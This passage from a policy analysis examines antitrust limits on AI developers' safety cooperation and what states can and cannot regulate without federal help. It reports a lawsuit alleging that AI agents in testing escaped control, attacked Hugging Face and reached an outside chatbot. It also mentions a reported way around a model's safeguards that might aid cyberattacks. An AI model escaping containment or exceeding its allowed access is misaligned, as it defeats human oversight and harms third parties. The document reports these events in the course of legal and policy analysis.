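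The developers' lawyers would therefore need to describe the benefits as benefits to competition. This is fairly easy for a common safety test, because it helps customers compare models, but much harder for a pause, which gives customers nothing new to compare.

### Which kinds of cooperation are riskiest?

The risk depends mainly on how directly an agreement limits what developers build and sell.

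| What competitors do together | Antitrust risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident data | Low | Including release plans or costs |
| Write common test standards | Fairly low | Choosing tests that keep rivals out |
| Use the same evaluator | Moderate | Letting it pass plans between rivals |
| Agree on conditions for release | High | Making one company's failed test delay another's model |
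| Agree on limits on training | Highest | Making the limits binding |

Sharing information about incidents has the clearest official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents. Joint testing can be similarly safe legally. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) suggests that they may have excluded unreleased models because they feared regulators.

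Common standards are usually lawful, though companies can abuse them. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The Supreme Court let a plastic conduit maker's antitrust suit go ahead. An AI safety test that only the richest companies could afford might also exclude rivals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies", according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

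The companies that signed the White House Accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, and the administration's support doesn't exempt those meetings from antitrust law. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up gasoline prices. The Supreme Court ruled that officials' approval was no defense without authorization from Congress.

A shared evaluator creates a different risk. METR, for example, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If an evaluator told one company when the other planned to release a model, the two could coordinate without speaking. Courts disagree about a similar problem. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two cases in which casino hotels used the same pricing software. The Third Circuit let the Atlantic City case continue because the hotels had allegedly pooled private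 data, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case.

A release condition might bar a company from releasing a model that can break into computers unaided until the model passes a particular safety test. Any developer can adopt this rule alone, in its safety framework. When rivals adopt it by agreement, they restrict one another's output, although only for models that fail the test.

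A limit on training applies even to models that would have been safe. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that Amodei's proposal could cover the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. The firm thinks a court would view developers more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research but each set their own schedules.

Felstead points out that firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties for leaving make a pause more likely to hold, but also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. A minimum participation clause would have the same drawback, because it puts in writing that each company's restraint depends on the others'.

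### Do developers need an exemption?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked the government to mediate between developers, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start working to give the public more confidence in its safety.

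Both can be right, because OpenAI needs no antitrust exemption to admit evaluators or pause its own training, but it might need one to agree with Anthropic on how fast both companies may develop AI.

Antitrust officials have been skeptical of an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the biggest companies from new rivals. The Biden administration's top antitrust officials also said that safety work needs no exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The request may also be broader than Amodei suggested in public. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

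Developers have four main ways to reduce the risk.

| Protection | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to sue | Suits by states and customers |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason and no tripled damages for joint research | Agreements that restrict output |
| New exemption from Congress | Whatever Congress writes | Foreign law |
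| Separate announcements | No agreement to challenge | Secret or implied understandings |

A business review letter is the quickest option to get. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust work, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred this kind of guidance to an exemption. But a letter describes only what the department intends to do, and states can still sue. In 2026, 12 state attorneys general challenged Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery after the department declined to, and they won concessions.

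General guidance has the same weakness, and there is little of it. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they began an inquiry into new ones. According to aicentral, they still hadn't replaced the old guidelines after comments closed in May.

The research act would help with joint safety testing. In the earlier example, it would cut the possible award from $1.44 billion to $480 million if the companies had notified the government of their venture. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow temporary output restrictions when a company discovers a specific danger.

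A new antitrust exemption could go further. In 2015, Congress exempted companies that share cyber threat information. *Senators sought AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. In mid-November, the Chamber's experts were still debating whether AI companies should have one.

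Under the Defense Production Act, the president can already sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and companies that follow them have a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. A court might doubt that slowing AI counts as national defense, and a president who has rejected a slowdown seems unlikely to sponsor one.

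### When do separate announcements become an agreement?

If Anthropic delays a training run and OpenAI then delays one too, each for its own reasons, they have no agreement. Courts don't infer a conspiracy from similar behavior alone.

Announcements that depend on what competitors do are riskier. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, of using an investor call to invite its only rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. Anthropic's research institute wrote in 2026 that it expected Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The institute presented this statement as a contribution to public policy, which makes it very different from a typical invitation to collude, but a plaintiff could still quote it.

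On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, six days after the companies' leaders had publicly supported pacing. The subscribers don't object to companies slowing down individually, but they argue that these companies agreed to do it together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A judge has refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

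The claim looks weak on the public evidence, because none of the leaders promised a particular speed. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. The Legal 500 describes a case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. But even a weak case is expensive to defend, which gives company lawyers a reason to advise against further talks.

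### Could a state shelter an agreement?

The Sherman Act restricts companies, not state governments. The Supreme Court established this in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), when it upheld a California program meant to raise raisin prices by letting growers sell only 30% of their crop freely. The Court upheld it even though more than 90% of the raisins left the state, so other Americans paid most of the cost. California grew nearly all the country's raisins at the time, much as it now has most of the leading AI developers.

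A state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it has clearly adopted a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises what they do. The Supreme Court set out these requirements in 1980 in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum*. California's wine-pricing law failed the second requirement because it made wholesalers charge the prices that producers filed, but no official set those prices or checked whether they were reasonable. The Court later added that supervisors must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto it, and not be active members of the industry.

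Suppose California passed a law to slow frontier training whenever safety research fell behind, even if doing so reduced competition. Developers could propose a limit. A state agency with no ties to them would hold hearings, change the limit if necessary and check that everyone complied. This would probably pass the Midcal test, but the plan could fail in other ways.

None of the current frontier laws would protect an agreement on limits from antitrust law, because they let each developer write its own safety framework and don't authorize joint limits. Supervision would also be difficult. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate the company's speed. An agency that couldn't judge the companies' figures might approve whatever they proposed, which wouldn't count as active supervision.

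Antitrust immunity also doesn't protect a state program from other legal challenges. The raisin program covered raisins grown in California, but a California limit on AI might have to cover training in Tennessee by a Texas company. That company could argue that California was unconstitutionally regulating business in other states. Texas's attorney general might sue under Texas antitrust law, where the Sherman Act's exception for states doesn't automatically apply. Congress could also override the program.

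In 2001 a federal appeals court considered a looser arrangement, the 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and the states. It found that a cigarette wholesaler had plausibly alleged an illegal cartel, and that the states didn't supervise prices closely enough to give the companies state-action immunity. The companies won anyway, because the law protects efforts to influence government, which the court thought included settling with the states. AI developers might get the same protection if they settled real lawsuits with many states, but probably not if they negotiated a slowdown among themselves and asked a governor to endorse it.

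Setting the limit by state law would be simpler. Developers that obey a law aren't conspiring, and they can lobby for it together without breaking antitrust rules. The state would then need enough leverage to make them obey, and would still face the constitutional challenge.

### Would a US waiver be enough?

A US waiver does not exempt developers from the European Union's competition law, which applies to agreements made elsewhere if they affect competition in Europe. The main EU treaty's ban on anticompetitive agreements specifically mentions limits on "technical development".

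The European Commission has enforced that ban against companies that held back a technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $6.8 billion for Anthropic at its late-2026 revenue rate.

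Developers can't ask the European Commission for an antitrust waiver in advance. The EU ended individual exemptions in 2004, and its only soft safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance doesn't bind courts.

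The companies would have to decide for themselves whether their agreement met the treaty's conditions for being justified. It must improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, and restrict competition no more than necessary. It also can't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the market, and it would be very hard to show that competition remained if every leading developer had joined. Leaving Europe out of the agreement wouldn't help, because a delayed training run delays the model for Europeans too.

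## What cannot be done without the federal government?

Without the federal government, states and developers can't control chip exports, test models against classified weapons information or bind China to an agreement, though they can supply disclosure, audits and liability on their own. A state could probably block a dangerous release, but so far only developers and the federal government have done anything similar.

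| Tool | Can states supply it? | Can developers supply it themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | Yes |
| Audits | Yes | Yes, if they give auditors real access |
| Liability | Yes | Only by contract |
| Blocking a release | Probably, but no state law does | Only for their own models |
| Classified weapons testing | No | No |
| Protecting weights from foreign governments | Minimum practices only | Partly |
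| Chip export controls | No | No |
| Agreements with China | Nothing binding | Only with Chinese companies |

Disclosure and audits don't depend on the federal government, because one large state is enough for either. Liability is also mainly a state matter, since most American law on injuries and deceptive business is state law. States can sue without an AI statute, and liability is stronger when more of them do, because each attorney general can sue over harm to that state's residents. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

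The threat of damages works less well for the largest disasters. A company with $20 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so the threat gives it no more reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster than a $20 billion one. But a court can also order a company to change its behavior before anything worse happens, and California is now asking for such an order.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

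On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two general laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53.

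According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. For weeks it allegedly missed signs that its agents were escaping, and it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when that company told it. OpenAI later told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public by the time of the suit, and that not all of them were successful attacks.

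An incident on September 20 may be the most awkward for OpenAI because it happened after the company had tightened security. An agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. This response might help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, in which California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

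California wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000 together. But penalties for misleading statements can be much larger, because each brochure or advertisement can count as a separate violation. On that basis, a California appeals court in 2022 upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants. An old consumer law could therefore cost a developer more than SB 53 would, even though SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is 400 times as high.

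A court order to change a developer's practices could matter more than any money the developer has to pay. For example, a judge might require OpenAI to make its training runs stop automatically when an agent escapes. That would also protect people outside California, because an escaped agent can attack a computer anywhere. The order would bind only OpenAI, though other developers might adopt the same practice to avoid being sued.

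The suit also shows how hard it is for a state to get information. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigations, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Fifteen states had jointly demanded answers in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A lawsuit is stronger than a joint letter because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents and punish it for refusing.

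California sued OpenAI despite having a lot to lose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is some evidence that a home state will act against its biggest AI companies, at least after a serious incident. No court has ruled on either claim, and judges may not accept that testing an AI model can be a public nuisance.

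### The federal order that took two models offline

The federal government moved much faster against two Anthropic models in June. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week and limited Mythos to selected organizations. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

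The controls applied to foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

The restrictions lasted 18 days, only three more than California normally gives a developer to report an incident. On June 26 Commerce let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. It lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

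Officials acted after an Amazon researcher reported a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic called this a narrow misunderstanding and said other available models could do the same. Outsiders couldn't easily judge who was right. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) noted three days after the order that the letter wasn't public, and warned that a series of such decisions could in effect become a rule without the public comment that normally precedes one.

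The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order, but the court may have little left to decide now that the government has retreated.

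Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law, because they restrict who can use a model rather than how dangerous it can be. If Anthropic had been able to check users' passports, it could have kept Fable available to Americans, including any who wanted to misuse it. Similarly, if a state banned a model only for its own residents, people elsewhere could still misuse it.

The federal government can also limit a model's release without issuing an order. On June 26, another developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A governor could make the same request, but a developer has more reason to agree when it comes from a government that has just forced a rival's models offline.

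### Why can't a state test for nuclear risks?

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five developers to test their models before release. CSIS says the tests cover the models' capabilities and national security implications. Meta wasn't among the five in June 2026, and the center can't make Meta take part because the agreements are voluntary.

Private evaluators can test for many dangers, but some weapons tests depend on government secrets. If a model gives ten suggestions for designing a nuclear weapon and only two would work, someone must know which two, and federal law treats nuclear weapon designs as classified. A state agency couldn't write the answer key, and letting a developer write it without federal supervision would be dangerous.

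Evaluating biological risks depends less on secret information, because much of the relevant science is public. Private evaluators can therefore do more of it, though they may not know which methods foreign weapons programs have tried.

A state could require developers to seek federal testing, or at least to disclose whether they had. But it can't make a federal agency run a test, share the result or keep its staff. If the federal government closed the center, states could replace some of its ordinary safety testing but not its classified testing.

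### Spies, chips and China

Developers can partly protect model weights themselves, because they control their own buildings, computers and hiring. State laws already make large developers describe their security practices. But defending against a foreign intelligence service also requires warnings about its methods and targets, which US intelligence agencies are the most likely to have. A state can't supply those warnings or screen employees against classified records.

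States may not even learn of a successful theft. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines reportable incidents so narrowly that a developer wouldn't have to report a foreign government copying its model and quietly using it. States could fix this by requiring developers to report any theft, but they would still need federal help to respond.

States have no comparable role in chip exports. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and courts have stopped states from imposing their own sanctions. In 2000 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business in Burma, because it interfered with the sanctions Congress had put under the president's control. A California ban on sending AI chips to China would probably fail for the same reason. Chipmakers could refuse to sell, but each would lose business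 to any rival that kept selling.

The Constitution also forbids states to make treaties, and it requires the consent of Congress for some lesser agreements with foreign governments. California was still able to link its carbon market to Quebec's. The first Trump administration sued, but a federal judge upheld the arrangement in 2020, partly because each side could still change its own program or leave. A state's AI agreement with China could follow that model, but it would do little to limit an AI race because either side could leave.

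American developers can make promises alongside Chinese companies, as they did in Seoul, but they can't inspect a Chinese data center without the Chinese government's permission. Only the two national governments could offer each other inspections or export concessions, or impose penalties, on a large scale.

### Three gaps that more states wouldn't close

The simplest gap in state enforcement is foreign developers without US assets. A state might win a judgment against one and never collect it, and having more states sue would not solve that problem. The federal government has stronger tools. A federal judge blocked Montana's ban on TikTok in 2023, partly because the state seemed to be intruding on foreign affairs, but in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting.

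States can stop their own agencies from using a foreign model, as several did with DeepSeek in 2025. But neither states nor AI developers can stop a foreign company from training its next model. Unless the other country cooperates, even the federal government can only make this harder, mainly by controlling chips.

No one, including the federal government, can fully control open-weight models that are already public. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, deleting it from American websites doesn't remove their copies. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting model weights exempted weights that anyone could download, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

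State laws also have trouble regulating modified copies of a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) says that the original developer isn't the frontier developer of a version that an unrelated person has modified. That person has the law's duties only if they meet its definition of a frontier developer. This is reasonable, since the original company can't supervise everyone who downloads its model, but a criminal who removes the safeguards from a copy won't file incident reports.

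Rules about open weights therefore have to apply before the weights are released. Afterward, governments can only make the model's dangerous uses harder, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A state could require this of sellers within its borders, but buyers could order from elsewhere.

Models used only inside a company are a different kind of gap, because state laws do cover them. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review a model before using it extensively internally, and to send officials regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

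The law is weakest, though, for companies that do everything internally. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, so it could use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing one. The duties about internal use apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded startup with few sales would be exempt.

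These gaps matter because the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Passing the same law in more states wouldn't close them, but California could close most of them by itself. It could require a confidential report before extensive internal use and replace the revenue test with one based on spending. These changes would cover the many developers that do their research in California. Texas or Congress would probably have to cover a developer that worked entirely in Texas.

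### Should states leave catastrophic risk to Washington?

One argument for leaving frontier AI regulation to the federal government is that a catastrophe won't stop at a state border. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, people in Ohio have as much at stake as people in California, but only Californians elect California's legislators. The federal government also has classified information, authority over exports and diplomats, which states lack.

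California applied similar reasoning to its own cities in SB 53, which overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If the danger is too big for San Francisco to handle separately, it may also be too big for California. But California replaced local rules with a state law, and Congress has no comparable law to replace the states' rules.

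The border argument also doesn't show that states will regulate too much. Most of the benefit of preventing a national disaster would go to the roughly 88% of Americans who live outside California and can't reward its legislators, which is a reason to expect too little state regulation. But those legislators might also regulate too much, by ignoring the harm to customers in Ohio when a model is delayed. Which effect is larger depends on the rule, and disclosure rules place very little burden on people in other states.

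Supporters of state action say it also leads to federal law. CSIS finds that a possible federal bill is drawing on the core elements of the state laws. The FRONTIER Act fits this description because it covers the same main subjects, though it has its own test for which companies count as large.

CSIS traces one important definition in state AI laws, the high computing threshold, to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and California put the same figure of 10^26 operations into law eight months later. States can therefore keep a federal idea in law until Congress is ready to use it, as well as invent new ones.

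Other industries suggest that state laws sometimes lead to federal ones. The first federal emission standards for cars, which applied to 1968 models, were based on California's. But all 50 states have passed data-breach notification laws, and Congress still hasn't passed a general one. Companies had adapted to the state laws, so a federal law may have seemed less urgent.

Alarm over the Mythos model moved the White House further in 2026 than the state laws had. CSIS reports that Mythos led the administration to consider government review of the most capable models before release, for the first time in Trump's second term. The administration settled for a voluntary scheme, then used export controls ten days later. When Washington acts may therefore depend on a dangerous model or a serious incident, but the state laws give Congress tested wording to use when it does.

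States can also make the handover easier. The Illinois amendment tells officials to designate federal rules that are at least roughly as strict as the state's, including on audits. A developer could then choose to comply with those rules instead. Officials could even designate voluntary federal guidance, which would become binding under Illinois law on any developer that chose it.
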